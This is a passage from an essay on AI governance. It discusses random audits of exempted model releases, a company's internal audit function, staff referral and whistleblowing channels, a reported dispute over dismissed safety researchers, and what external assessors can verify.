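Nuclear inspectors already read a sample of the changes that operators screened out, but they try to pick the important ones instead of drawing at random. Inspectors who know what to look for find more serious faults this way. A random sample also covers decisions that look harmless on paper, and it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the screeners are wrong. An auditor with time to read 20 decisions could pick ten and draw the other ten at random.

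In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should have internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors, as many large firms in other industries do. The auditors would tell the board whether the company's risk management works and would hear concerns from staff. Checking random samples of exempted releases would fit this role, though Schuett does not design it around that task.

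Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. Random checks have a more basic problem, because an auditor can sample only from a list, and even a complete list of exemptions would miss a release like Microsoft's test in India. The auditor would do better to start from a list that staff keep for other reasons, such as the log of models running on the company's servers, and ask to see the review or exemption for each entry.

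### Referral by staff

Employees may know about an unreviewed model before any auditor does. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise risks with directors, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

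A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned the limits on sharing such information. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to its leaders, and claimed that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

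Even if the researchers broke a rule, their colleagues may still conclude that raising a safety concern is risky. Whether dismissal was justified depends on what they shared, with whom and why, and on how OpenAI treats similar breaches by staff who do not work on safety. Only someone who could see the investigation and compare it with other cases could judge this, and OpenAI has not announced an outside review of the dismissals.

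A company has good reason to punish some leaks, since details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers. But an employee who wants to refer a release to a safety board usually needs to disclose very little. She can name the model and the date and ask the board to find out whether anyone reviewed it. If company policy stated that sending such a message to the safety board, the directors or an internal auditor never counts as mishandling information, staff would know of at least one safe way to raise a concern, whatever they thought of the dismissals.

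The company could also require the board to answer each referral in writing before the launch, or within a few days if the model was already in use. An employee who found the answer unconvincing could take it to the directors. Letting any employee stop a launch would invite people to use that power in ordinary disputes, and the board might come to treat every referral as a nuisance.

An engineer can also speak to assessors on site without sending anything outside the building. If she told Apollo's team that a model had not gone through its review, Apollo could not publish her account on her word alone, but it could look for confirmation in the records OpenAI had agreed to show it. If the model was outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for more records.
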